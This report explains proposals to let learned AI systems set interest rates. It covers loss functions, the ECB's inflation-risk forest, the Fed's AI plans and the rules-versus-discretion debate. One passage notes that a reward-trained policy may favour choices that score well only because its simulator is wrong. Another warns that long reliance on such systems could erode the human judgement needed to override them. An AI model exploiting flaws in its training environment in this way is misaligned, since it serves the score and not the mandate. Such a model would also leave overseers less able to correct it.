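# Delegating monetary policy to learned AI systems and the Lucas critique

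## What would it mean to let an AI system set interest rates, and who proposes it?

Central banks, such as the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in the United States and the European Central Bank, conduct monetary policy by steering interest rates and the supply of money. At the Fed, the people on the Federal Open Market Committee make these decisions, meeting eight times a year (Zaring and Zhang, 2023). Delegating monetary policy to an AI system would mean handing some or all of that committee's work to a program that has learned from data how to choose a rate. The wish to replace central bankers with a machine is decades old. The main theoretical worry about a machine that learns is the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that economic relationships estimated under one policy can shift when the policy changes, because people act on the policy they expect.

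### The policy rate and the mandate

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets or steers. In the United States, it is the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. When it changes, banks change the rates they charge on mortgages, car loans and business credit. The Fed raises the policy rate to cool borrowing and spending (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed chair Warsh sidesteps Senate questions on inflation, AI, contact with Trump*). Sellers then face weaker demand, so they raise prices more slowly and hire fewer people. A cut has the opposite effects.

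The economist Milton Friedman, answering questions from members of Congress in *Monetary Policy Structures* (1984), said that a change in money growth first affects total spending one or two quarters later and takes about two years to affect inflation. He was describing money growth, not the policy rate, but rate changes also act with a delay. Whoever sets the rate therefore has to rely on a forecast of the economy.

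Expected inflation changes the real cost of borrowing at a given interest rate. A borrower who pays 5 percent and expects prices to rise 2 percent a year bears a real cost of about 3 percent. If the borrower comes to expect 4 percent inflation, the real cost falls to about 1 percent, even though the central bank hasn't changed its rate. Expectations also affect prices directly. A union that expects 4 percent inflation asks for a raise to cover it, and a firm that expects its supplies to cost more raises its own prices in advance. A central bank has to do much less to control inflation when expectations are what economists call anchored, meaning that the public still believes inflation will return to the target even while it is temporarily off it.

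A central bank's mandate is the set of goals the law gives it. A paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University lists the Fed's goals as stable prices, maximum employment and moderate long-term interest rates. People usually leave out the third and call this a dual mandate. The law sets no number for any of these goals, and the Fed itself chose to interpret "stable prices" as 2 percent inflation a year.

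A program needs numbers. The usual way to supply them is a loss function, a formula that scores outcomes by their distance from the goals:

L = (inflation − target)² + w(output gap)²

The output gap is how far production is above or below the level the economy can sustain, and it stands in for employment. A lower L is better. Squaring makes a two-point miss count four times as much as a one-point miss, and makes overshooting as bad as undershooting. Because today's interest rate affects the economy for several years, a designer would normally add up L over many future quarters, usually giving distant ones less weight.

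The weight w decides how much lost production the central bank will accept in order to bring inflation back to target. Suppose that an oil shock has pushed inflation to 4 percent against a target of 2, and that the bank has three options, with invented but plausible results:

| Choice | Inflation | Output gap | L if w = 0.1 | L if w = 1 | L if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the rate | 4% | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
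| Raise it moderately | 3% | −1.5% | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Raise it sharply | 2% | −3% | 0.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |

The economy is the same in every column, but the sharp rise scores best at w = 0.1, the moderate rise at w = 1, and leaving the rate unchanged at w = 2.

No statute sets the value of w. Orphanides (2024), in *The Federal Reserve's Evolving Interpretation and Implementation of Its Mandate*, calls the mandate muddled because it has never explicitly made price stability the primary goal, and argues that the Fed put undue emphasis on employment in the 1970s and again in the recent past. In the formula, that would mean w rose too high. *What Is the Monetary Standard* (2023) compares the choice to juggling: the committee can keep one ball in the air, price stability, and rely on the price system to bring full employment, or it can try to juggle both. Economists disagree about which view of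 the economy is right, but the Fed still has to pick one. A human committee can leave that choice vague or let each member make it differently, but anyone who writes a loss function has to choose a value for w.

### How a program learns to set a rate

A reaction function is the mapping from economic conditions to the policy rate. Every central bank has one, at least in the sense that outsiders can describe how its committee tends to respond to, say, a jump in unemployment. Some are explicit, like the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the rate from inflation and the output gap. A learned policy is a reaction function produced by training on data or in a simulator rather than written by hand.

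One way to produce a learned policy is reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error in an environment that returns a numerical reward. Here the environment is a simulated economy. In each simulated quarter, the program receives the current inflation rate, output gap and policy rate, and chooses the next rate. The simulator computes the resulting inflation and production and returns a reward, typically −L. Over thousands of simulated histories, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal parameters so that choices followed by high rewards over the next several quarters become more likely. Training uses a simulator because no country would accept thousands of bad rate decisions while a program improved. The simulator's equations come largely from data that the economy produced while human committees were setting rates.

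Designers can train a program to imitate a committee's past decisions without a simulator or a loss function. They pair the figures the committee had at each meeting with the rate it chose, and train the program to reproduce that choice. A newsletter from the financial news outlet Blockworks describes an extreme version, in which simulations of former Fed chairs Paul Volcker, Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke set interest rates, and presidents appoint whichever simulated banker suits their worries about inflation or growth.

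The two methods fail in different ways. A program that imitates a committee inherits its implicit w and its mistakes. If Orphanides is right about the 1970s, a program that copied the decisions of those years would also put too much weight on employment. A program that minimises a loss could in principle do better than any past committee, but its training favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including choices that score well only because the simulator is wrong. A general-purpose language model asked for a rate fits neither description neatly. It was trained on a great deal of writing about central banking, but it may never have been given an L to minimise or a list of decisions to match.

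### Four degrees of delegation

"Letting AI set interest rates" can describe quite different arrangements. In the mildest, the system forecasts inflation or unemployment, and the committee weighs the forecast along with everything else. Sophia Kazinnik and Erik Brynjolfsson's *AI and the Fed* stays near this end of the range, treating AI as a support for the Fed's decisions and its staff's daily tasks. A system can also recommend a rate, which has no force until the committee adopts it. If the system sets a default rate, that rate takes effect unless humans override it. If the system's decision is binding, the committee cannot override it, and the only remedy is to change the system or the law behind it.

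One of these arrangements can gradually become another. A committee that has adopted forty recommendations in a row may find the forty-first hard to refuse, especially if bond traders have already bet on it. An override is also only as useful as the judgement of the people who hold it. The same issue arose over White House economic advice in October 2026, when Jason Furman, a former chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, said that if he had the job again he would rely on AI tools over staff economists for much of the daily analysis. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collected the replies. Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, pointed out that Furman's junior staff had gone on to senior posts in economic policy, which no model does. Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, said that AI tools at two federal offices had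 instead raised demand for research so much that the offices needed more economists. None of them was talking about interest rates, but if Sahm is right, a central bank that relies on a system for twenty years could run short of people able to tell when to override it, even if it keeps the legal power to do so.

### What "aligned with the mandate" requires

A system that sets or proposes the policy rate is aligned with the mandate if its objective expresses the mandate and its behaviour still achieves the mandate after the public has adapted to the system.

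A system can fail the first condition before anyone deploys it. The designers may pick a w that Congress would not recognise as reflecting its mandate. They may rely on a poor estimate of the output gap, which nobody can observe directly. The formula itself is also open to dispute, because it counts production above the sustainable level as a loss, and a legislator who voted for "maximum employment" might not. An imitator has no written objective, so it meets the condition only if the decisions it copies served the mandate.

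The second condition can fail even when the objective is perfect. A system might be trained on data from decades when firms and unions trusted the 2 percent target. In those data, inflation that rose above target tended to come back down with little apparent help from higher rates. The system could learn that raising rates reduces output and does almost nothing to lower inflation, and so leave rates unchanged whenever inflation rose. Once firms and unions noticed, they would have no reason to keep expecting 2 percent inflation, so inflation would stop returning to target on its own and the bank would miss its target.

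Human committees can also fail in both ways, so the fair comparison is between a learned policy and an actual central bank's record.

### Who argues for delegation, and who against

Nearly every advocate invokes Friedman. In his 1984 remarks, he asked Congress to imagine that the Fed had followed his advice of twenty years earlier and made the quantity of money grow by a steady 3 percent a year. He argued that the country would have avoided the inflation of those two decades, and that the Fed would have shrunk to a modest accounting agency, at which point "you might as well replace it with a computer". He thought that officials, like everyone else, pursue their own interests, and that nobody at the Fed stood to gain from a policy that would make the institution dull. He also objected on democratic grounds to unelected people holding the power to create a major inflation or recession.

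In an interview that the Cato Institute published shortly before 2000, Friedman described a computer that would print the same number of dollars every month. He still favoured the idea in one of his last interviews, quoted in *Mac or PC?* (Mankiw, 2007), but added that it depends very much on the programming. He had in mind money growth of something like 3 to 5 percent a year. He accepted that a wise and talented manager would, on rare occasions, do better than the fixed rate, but said the machine would prevent the major disasters.

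Friedman's computer is very different from a learned policy. It fixes the quantity of money without responding to any data, and leaves the interest rate to the market. Its appeal was that it left nobody any discretion to misuse. A system trained on a loss function reintroduces discretion at the design stage, when people choose w, the data and the simulator. So someone who shares Friedman's distrust of central bankers may have no reason to want a learned policy.

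The same gap shows in a remark by Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican from North Dakota, at the April 2026 Senate hearing on Kevin Warsh's nomination as Fed chair. Cramer said the Fed should just have an AI chairman, because it would be "completely neutral". The Cato Institute (2026) reported the line with approval but doubted that he was serious, and Cramer's own press release on the hearing leaves it out. According to the release, Cramer found it curious that people expect someone whom one politician nominates and a hundred others vote on to have no philosophy, and he pressed Warsh on how often the Fed's votes are unanimous. Replacing appointees with a program would not make policy neutral, because a program with a weight w still favors either the worker who loses a job or the saver whose money loses value. It applies a fixed view of that trade-off that somebody chose, though that view may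 be more consistent than a committee's.

The most prominent recent proposal came on 26 November 2026 from Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Greenspan and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, in a New York Times guest essay headlined "Price Stability. Max Employment. Leave It to the Bots." He declared that thanks to advances in AI "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come", and named the system Milton. His podcast episode *Central Banks in a Bind* (2026) had covered AI in monetary policymaking the month before. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve*, welcomed the proposal as overdue; his own blog posts asking for a bot at the Fed go back to 2009. The name Milton honours Friedman, but the headline gives the machine both of the Fed's main goals, so it would have to trade them off, which Friedman's computer would never do. "Leave it to the bots" also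 suggests something close to the binding end of the scale.

Central bankers have mostly answered that they need room for judgement in slowdowns, emergencies and crises. *The Fed Chair Matters Less Than the Rules They Follow*, the Cato commentary on the hearing, reports this objection and rejects it. Piero Cipollone, a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, addressed AI specifically at a conference in Rome in July 2024. According to Agence Europe's *Piero Cipollone believes that AI presents both potential and risks for economy*, he expected AI to change how the bank does its economic analysis, statistics and communication, but he warned against relying on it too heavily and held that judgement, responsibility and decisions should stay with humans.

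## What do central banks already let machine learning do?

Economists at the European Central Bank had already been using a machine-learning model for about a year and a half to help prepare policy decisions when the bank's Cipollone said in July 2024 that those decisions should stay with humans. The model forecasts euro-area inflation and estimates how far actual inflation might differ from the forecast, but it doesn't propose an interest rate. It therefore belongs to the first of the four degrees of delegation (forecasting, recommending a rate, setting a default, deciding outright), as do the other working tools that central banks described in 2025 and 2026.

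### The European Central Bank's inflation-risk model

The Governing Council, which sets the policy rate at the European Central Bank (ECB), considers both the most likely path of inflation, called the baseline, and the risks around it. A baseline of 2 percent is more worrying if 3 percent is considerably more likely than 1 percent. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026), published on the ECB's blog on 21 April 2026, describes the model that ECB staff use to estimate such risks. According to the post, the model entered the toolkit for preparing monetary policy at the end of 2022. The post also compares the model's forecasts for 2025 with the official ones. Three economists had already published a working paper about the model in 2023, and Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, had discussed its risk estimates in a speech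 in February 2024. Cingari (2026), in *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*, nevertheless treated the post as a disclosure.

Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes use a quantile regression forest in their working paper *Density forecasts of inflation*. Its inputs are recent inflation and 60 monthly indicators, with data going back to December 1991. Some indicators measure costs, such as wages, commodity prices and exchange rates. Others measure economic activity, expected inflation, and financial conditions, including interest rates and bank lending.

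The building block is a regression tree. To forecast inflation over the next six months, for example, the procedure pairs each past month's indicators with inflation over the six months that followed. It then finds the single split that best separates months before high inflation from months before low inflation, such as whether firms' expectations for their own selling prices were above a certain level. It splits each of the two groups again, perhaps by wage growth in one and by oil prices in the other, and continues until further splits stop helping or would leave fewer than ten months in a group. The final groups are called leaves. Running today's indicators through the same splits leads to one leaf, which contains past months that resembled the present in the ways that mattered for inflation.

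A single tree fits the noise in its data too closely, so Lenza and colleagues grow 500 of them. Each tree gets a different random resample of the past months, and each split can use only a random third of the variables, so the trees differ and their errors partly cancel. An ordinary forest would average the results into one number, but Lenza and colleagues use a quantile forest, which keeps the spread of past inflation rates in the leaves so that they can calculate percentiles. If 16 percent of those rates lie below 2.1 percent and another 16 percent lie above 2.7, the range from 2.1 to 2.7 covers the middle 68 percent, which is the band that the ECB plots.

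Most of the ECB's other models are linear, so a shock twice as large has twice the effect. In a 2023 account of the forest, the ECB suggested that inflation may not work this way, because firms may change their prices much faster, and by proportionately more, after a large shock than after a small one. A forest can capture this because it allows wage growth to matter a great deal in one group of months and hardly at all in another.

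The same construction limits the model's range to inflation rates that have already occurred, apart from some smoothing at the edges, so it cannot extend far beyond the highest rate in the data. Lenza and colleagues found that the forest had difficulty with the surge in inflation after the pandemic. Their linear benchmark model had difficulty too, so the forest's dependence on past rates can't be the whole explanation.

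### Its record against the official projections

To test the model, Lenza and colleagues trained it on data up to the start of 2002 and made forecasts. They then added three months of data and forecast again, repeating this step to the end of 2022. They compared the middle of each forecast range with the projections that the Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro area's national central banks) had published at the time. The table gives, in percentage points, the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss that counts large misses more heavily. Headline inflation covers all consumer prices, and core inflation leaves out energy and food.

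| Months ahead | Headline, forest | Headline, Eurosystem | Core, forest | Core, Eurosystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

At six months, the forest and the Eurosystem's economists are about equally accurate. At twelve months, the forest's error is about a fifth larger on both measures. The comparison was uneven in both directions, because the forest used data that included later revisions, while the economists could allow for things that no indicator yet showed, such as a coming increase in value-added tax. Lenza and colleagues call the forest a complement to existing methods rather than a substitute, which seems right given these results.

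The weakness at twelve months matters more for monetary policy than for a firm planning next quarter's prices. Much of the effect of a rate change on inflation arrives after a year or more, beyond the longest horizon in the test. The forest is therefore most useful for judging where inflation is heading before a new rate decision has had time to affect it. It also does not estimate what inflation would be if the ECB chose a different rate, and a system would need that estimate to make sensible recommendations.

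The 2025 record concerns these shorter horizons. ECB staff ran the model for the first quarter of that year on 17 October and 29 November 2024 and again on 28 January 2025, whereas the Eurosystem produces projections only once a quarter. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, most or all of the model's range for core inflation was above the official projection, and actual inflation then exceeded that projection by 0.2 percentage points. The official projection was more accurate when it was closer to the middle of the model's range.

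That is a good year, but it consists of only two correct warnings in four quarters, and two of the post's four authors had helped build the model. Timing may explain part of the success, since the last run for each quarter could use figures published after the official projection. The twenty-year test is better evidence, and it shows a smaller advantage.

### How the model reaches the Governing Council

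According to Arce and colleagues, the forest helps produce the short-term inflation forecast and the assessment of risks around the baseline. If the official projection falls near the bottom of the forest's range, staff read this as a risk that inflation will exceed the projection. They can also trace which indicators moved the result. In 2025 these were mainly wages and firms' selling-price expectations.

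The forest is one of many models the ECB uses. The ECB's *Central banking models in times of uncertainty* (2026) describes a portfolio of models that feed into the projections, the tests of how much the baseline depends on assumptions about oil prices or government budgets, and the judgement about whether risks are mostly upward or downward. Slides by the ECB (2025) chart the forest's short-term estimates alongside staff projections and financial market prices. Staff also add their own judgement through an internal survey about the risks, and the Governing Council then makes the policy decision.

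ECB staff have recently adopted the same method for nowcasting GDP, which means estimating current output before the official figures arrive. A nowcast informs a rate decision even less directly than an inflation forecast does, but a wrong one can still mislead a committee about whether the economy needs support.

### How common such tools are

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, uses AI mostly on text. Cingari reports that its president, Joachim Nagel, told a conference in Frankfurt in December 2025 that the bank had AI assistants for working with text, tools for analysing documents, and a model named MILA that evaluates communications from euro-area central banks. These tools can affect what an economist notices in a statement or a stack of reports. They belong at the mild end of the first degree because they interpret what people have written and don't estimate anything about the economy.

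Surveys suggest that nearly all central banks are interested in AI, but that deep use is less common. Cova (2026), in *AI readiness in central banks*, links the growing interest to AI's potential to support a wide range of central banks' work. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, surveyed 60 jurisdictions in autumn 2024 through its Irving Fisher Committee on Central Bank Statistics, according to Naudon (2025), in *IFC survey on central banks' use of AI and ML*. The BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* reports that 33 percent of central banks were discussing internal uses of AI extensively, 62 percent moderately and 5 percent not at all. Discussion is a weak measure of use, but the BIS's *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (2025) also described central banks as actively experimenting and apparently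 quick to adopt new data-science techniques, including in economic research and statistics.

By January 2026, the SEACEN Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) described central banks as more focused than two years earlier on putting AI to use while protecting the financial system and keeping control of their own data. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, almost 50 percent higher than in 2023 and 2024.

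But an average score doesn't show whether staff are summarising documents with a chatbot or forecasting inflation with a random forest. The Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF), a research group, looked more closely at ten central banks and found that more than 60 percent had no AI tools supporting their core operations. According to NDTV's *World's central banks are wary of AI, struggling to quit the dollar*, the banks that had gone furthest with AI were also the most cautious about its risks, and one participant insisted that "decisions must remain with people". The banks were discussing AI partly as investors of their own reserves, so their answers are only indirect evidence about rate-setting.

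The same discussions suggest that skills and money are the main limits on adoption. In OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), the banks differ more in whether they have data scientists, secure computer systems and a budget than in how enthusiastic they are. A 2026 BIS overview likewise identifies data quality and computing infrastructure as the main difficulties. If these are the obstacles, central banks could adopt machine learning faster without changing their views on who should make policy decisions.

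### The Federal Reserve's plans

The Fed has announced plans for AI faster than it has produced working tools. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, has pressed the cautious institution to use more generative AI. By August, according to Axios' *How Kevin Warsh is rewiring the Fed*, dozens of employees were experimenting in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, to see whether the technology could give them better data and analysis. These experiments involve tools of the first degree. Warsh hopes that live information from retailers, banks and other companies will eventually be a better guide to inflation and growth than government surveys, which arrive late and need revising. Meanwhile, the committee still analyses government statistics and adjusts the policy rate in the usual way.

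Warsh has also tried something a little closer to advice. Before taking office, he built two bots, Milton and Tobin, from the collected works of Milton Friedman and the economist James Tobin, and consulted them on current economic questions. A bot would reach the second degree if a policymaker asked it what the rate should be and the answer went before the committee. Warsh's bots did not reach it, because he consulted them privately and did not yet have a vote.

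Around the start of summer 2026, Warsh announced five task forces of outside experts. The one on AI is charged with assessing the "economic impact of new general-purpose technologies" to inform the Fed's policy judgements, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026). Its leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic. They are studying how AI affects jobs and productivity, which bears on the right interest rate but is separate from using AI to choose it. At the group's conference on 16 November, Warsh spoke about faster growth, job losses and a possible fall in share prices. He said Fed staff had begun working through scenarios for AI's effects, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*.

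At a Senate hearing in July, Senator Tina Smith, a Democrat from Minnesota, asked whether people likely to profit from AI were the right ones to advise on its effects on workers. Warsh replied, "We haven't outsourced this decision to three people", referring to Andreessen, Sharma and Jones of the task force. According to FedScoop's *Fed won't outsource AI decisions to task force helmed by tech titans* (2026), he was promising that he and 18 colleagues would weigh the group's recommendations themselves. He made no promise about how much of their analysis would come from machines.

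In his most quoted statement on that subject, Warsh said in October that AI is going to "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made* (2026) takes the line from a post by the reporter Nick Timiraos, who explains that Warsh expected the change to come through better forecasts. Warsh complained that the Fed has to "torture data with old-fashioned models" to find the underlying trend in inflation, and expected this to end soon. Taken literally, he was predicting that AI would greatly change monetary policy while staying at the first degree of delegation.

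### How a forecast can steer a vote

That prediction is less odd than it sounds. Write x for the economic data, f(x) for the inflation forecast that a model produces from them, and g for the way a committee usually responds to a forecast. The policy rate is then

rate = g(f(x))

The committee casts every vote and supplies g, the principles its members vote by. But the reaction function, which maps data to the interest rate, combines g with the model, f. Replacing the model therefore changes interest rates even if g stays the same.

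Suppose a committee tends to raise its rate by 1.5 points for each additional point of forecast inflation. If a new model forecast inflation 0.2 points higher than the old one, the committee would tend to set its rate 0.3 points higher. The Eurosystem's forecasts of core inflation missed by that same 0.2 points in two quarters of 2025. For comparison, the Fed's increase in September 2026, its first since 2023, was a quarter of a point, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). Anyone who knows how the committee responds to forecasts (g) can turn such a forecast into a rate, so the forecast works much like a recommendation.

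A model can have this effect without changing the baseline forecast. Suppose staff expect inflation of 2 percent, which is the target, and the committee sees no reason to act. A risk model then gives a one in four chance that inflation will be 3 percent and a three in four chance that it will be 2 percent. The most likely outcome is still 2 percent, but the average is now 2.25 percent. A committee that wants to minimize the squared deviation of inflation from target, as in the loss function L, does best by responding to the average, so it has a reason to tighten a little. The ECB's forest supplies this kind of information.

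Committee members can still reject a forecast, ask for another, or trust what they hear from businesses instead, so g is never as steady as the formula suggests. At the ECB, other models and the staff's own judgement also reduce the forest's influence.

Staff judgement is the safeguard that better models are most likely to weaken. Arce and colleagues note in a footnote that a method that can capture very general patterns may reduce the need for expert judgement, especially where experts have been making up for the limits of older models. Lenza and colleagues provide some evidence that their forest overlaps with expert judgement. They compared the forest and the official projections with a purely linear forecast and found that the two tended to depart from it in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.4 at three and six months and 0.3 at nine and twelve. Since the Eurosystem's models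 are mostly linear, they attribute the official departures largely to judgement. Correlations of that size leave most of what the experts do unexplained, so the forest could replace only part of it. Still, if ECB staff made fewer corrections by hand, they might lose skill, as Sahm feared would happen in economic advice.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far any of this has already happened. Arce and colleagues say that the forest made a "tangible difference" in interpreting conflicting indicators after the pandemic, but they name no rate decision that it changed. The ECB could find out by preparing each quarter's risk assessment with and without the forest, then asking Governing Council members after the vote whether they would have chosen a different rate based on the other version.

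## Do fixed rules do better than human judgement?

Economists were arguing about how to replace central bankers' judgement with a formula long before anyone could train a program to forecast inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Formulation of Monetary Policy by the Federal Reserve*, written when Alan Greenspan was chair, asked whether the economy would be better off if a simple rule, rather than Greenspan and his colleagues, set the policy rate, and answered that "a surprising number of economists would answer yes".

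This is the debate over rules and discretion. Under a rule, the central bank fixes in advance how the policy rate will respond to the economy, while under discretion policymakers choose the rate that looks best at each meeting. Friedman complained that policymakers know too little about the delays in monetary policy and serve their own interests. Better data and a well-designed program might answer both complaints. But in 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published an argument for rules that applies even to a policymaker with perfect knowledge and no selfish motives.

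### Time inconsistency

In Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), choosing the best action at every moment leads to a worse result than following a rule, even though the policymaker wants what the public wants and knows exactly what each policy will do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses how surprising it is that this problem arises even in a society of identical households, whereas it is easy to see why people complain about a greedy despot.

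One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. But once the houses exist, its best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, build on the plain, and get their dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that was best when announced is no longer best after people have acted. A law against building on the plain would solve it.

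In monetary policy, wage contracts take the place of the houses. A union that expects 2 percent inflation may sign for a 2 percent raise. The central bank can then allow a little more inflation, which makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more. The union knows this before it signs, so it asks for a bigger raise. The Nobel Prize committee (2004), which honoured Kydland and Prescott, presented their work as a response to the Lucas critique because it gave a central role to people's beliefs about how policymakers decide.

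### A worked economy

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, developed the monetary example into a model in which the public works out what the policymaker will do. A version with simple numbers has two equations, with everything in percent:

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × output gap

loss = (inflation − 2)² + (output gap − 2)²

In the first equation, production can exceed its sustainable level only if inflation exceeds what people expected. The loss function has an output target of 2, instead of the zero used earlier in the report. Barro and Gordon justify such a target on the grounds that income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work and so keep normal production below what society would like.

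Suppose everyone expects 2 percent inflation. If the policymaker delivers it, the output gap is zero and the loss is 4. But each extra point of output raises inflation by only half a point, so the policymaker can cut the loss to 0.8 by choosing an output gap of 1.6 percent and inflation of 2.8 percent.

People notice this. The table shows what happens if they always expect last year's inflation to continue and the policymaker minimises the loss one year at a time.

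| Year | Expected inflation | Output gap | Inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 15.9 |
| Eventually | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 20.0 |

By the third year, the loss is already above the 4 that the policymaker would have had by sticking to 2 percent. Inflation stops rising at 6 percent, with production back where it started, because the harm from a further surprise rise in inflation would then equal the benefit from the extra output.

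In Barro and Gordon's model, the public knows that a policymaker facing expectations of 2 percent inflation would choose 2.8, so it never expects 2 percent. It expects 6 percent from the start, because that is the only expectation the policymaker would choose to match. A policymaker who could make a binding commitment to 2 percent would have the same output and a loss of 4 instead of 20.

Wanting low inflation doesn't help much once people expect 6 percent. If the policymaker insisted on 2 percent that year, the first equation would give an output gap of −8, and the loss would be 100. Barro and Gordon say that urging a policymaker in this position to keep prices stable is like advising a firm to produce more from the same inputs. Kydland and Prescott add that the problem can arise even when policymakers care about the whole future, because they may have no way to make their successors consider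 how tomorrow's policy affects today's wage contracts.

The amount of excess inflation depends on the loss function. If output had half the weight of inflation, inflation would settle at 4 percent, and with a tenth of the weight it would settle at 2.4 percent. With an output target of zero there would be no excess inflation, so the model is a weaker description of central banks that don't try to push production above its sustainable level. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) showed that reputation may also restrain a policymaker who cares enough about the future.

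### The Taylor rule

The economist John Taylor supplied the best-known formula. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed what everyone now calls the Taylor rule:

policy rate = inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap + 2

The first 2 is the inflation target. The last 2 is an estimate of the neutral real rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. When inflation is 2 percent and the output gap is zero, the formula gives a policy rate of 4 percent. If an oil shock pushes inflation to 4 percent while the gap stays at zero, the formula gives 4 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 7 percent.

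In that example, inflation rose by two points and the policy rate by three, so the real cost of borrowing rose from 2 to 3 percent. This follows the Taylor principle, which is that the policy rate must rise by more than one point for each point of extra inflation. If the central bank had raised its rate by only 0.8 points for each point, the rate would have gone from 4 to 5.6 percent, and the real cost of borrowing would have fallen from 2 to 1.6 percent. Households and firms would have borrowed more just when the bank wanted them to spend less. Under such a policy, the belief that inflation will rise can be enough to make it rise, because that belief lowers the real cost of borrowing.

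Unlike Friedman's rule for money growth, Taylor's formula can cushion a recession, but it needs an estimate of the output gap. Taylor never meant policymakers to follow it automatically. He wanted to keep the idea of a rule useful in a setting where, he wrote, it is "practically impossible to follow mechanically any particular algebraic formula". Among the degrees of delegation, his formula is a recommendation to the committee.

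### The Fed before and after 1979

American inflation had reached double digits when Paul Volcker became chair of the Fed in August 1979, and it fell sharply in the 1980s. Robert Hetzel's *The Taylor Rule* summarises Taylor's explanation, which is that the Fed raised its interest rate by less than the rise in inflation before 1979 and by more than the rise afterwards.

Clarida, Galí and Gertler (2000), in *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability*, tested this with quarterly data from 1960 to 1996. They estimated how the policy rate responded to expected inflation and the output gap, separately for the years before and after Volcker's arrival at the Fed. For each additional point of expected inflation, the Fed eventually raised its rate by about 0.83 points before Volcker and 2.15 points after. By these estimates, the Fed of the 1960s and 1970s broke the Taylor principle.

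That is good evidence for responding strongly to inflation, but weaker evidence for binding a central bank to a formula, because Volcker and Greenspan had as much discretion as earlier chairs and used it differently.

Taylor measures discretion as the distance between the actual policy rate and the one his formula gives. Taylor (2011) used this measure to argue that the Fed kept rates too low from 1965 to 1979, repeatedly raising them to stop inflation and then giving up too soon. In *Deviations from Rules-Based Policy and Their Effects* (2014), Alex Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, David Papell and Ruxandra Prodan used statistical tests for shifts in the average distance to divide recent history into periods when the Fed was close to a rule and periods when it was far from one. With the original Taylor rule, policy was close to the formula until 1974 and from 1985 to 2000, and far from it from 1974 to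 1985 and after 2000. They scored inflation and unemployment in each period with several loss functions, and the periods close to the rule had lower losses.

The pattern is striking, but it doesn't establish that staying close to the rule caused the better results. A committee can easily stay close to a formula when little is going wrong, and the oil shocks and the 2008 financial crisis both fell in periods when policy was far from the rule. The distance measure also treats rates above the formula the same as rates below it, so Volcker's campaign against inflation, probably the most admired use of discretion in the Fed's history, counts as a departure. The two studies also disagree about the late 1960s and early 1970s, which Taylor calls discretionary but Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and colleagues place close to the rule, partly because they used the figures available when rates were set.

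### What policymakers could see at the time

Orphanides argued in a series of papers in the early 2000s that past policy should be judged using the data officials had at the time. Today's data show that productivity growth had slowed, but officials in the 1970s did not know this. They thought the economy could produce far more than it could, so they saw a large negative output gap where later estimates show a small one or none.

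The mistake greatly changes the interest rate that the Taylor rule gives. With inflation of 6 percent and a true output gap of zero, the rule gives 10 percent. If officials believe the gap is −8 percent, an invented but not absurd figure for the period, it gives 6 percent, and the real interest rate is zero. Orphanides found that the rule, applied to the estimates of the time, would have led to policy much like the Fed's actual policy, so the Fed could have followed the rule and still had the inflation of the 1970s. Using Fed staff forecasts, he also estimated that the Fed raised its rate more than one-for-one with forecast inflation even before 1979. In his account, the Fed's error was to respond too strongly to an output gap that it had badly misjudged.

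This argument contradicts Clarida, Galí and Gertler on the Taylor principle, and the dispute is unresolved. The argument is strongest against rules that put a large weight on the output gap. Halving that weight would reduce the four-point error in the example to two points. Designers of a learned policy face the same danger, but it is harder to see. A program trained on revised data for the 1970s would learn to rely on an output gap that nobody could have observed at the time.

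### 150 years of American policy

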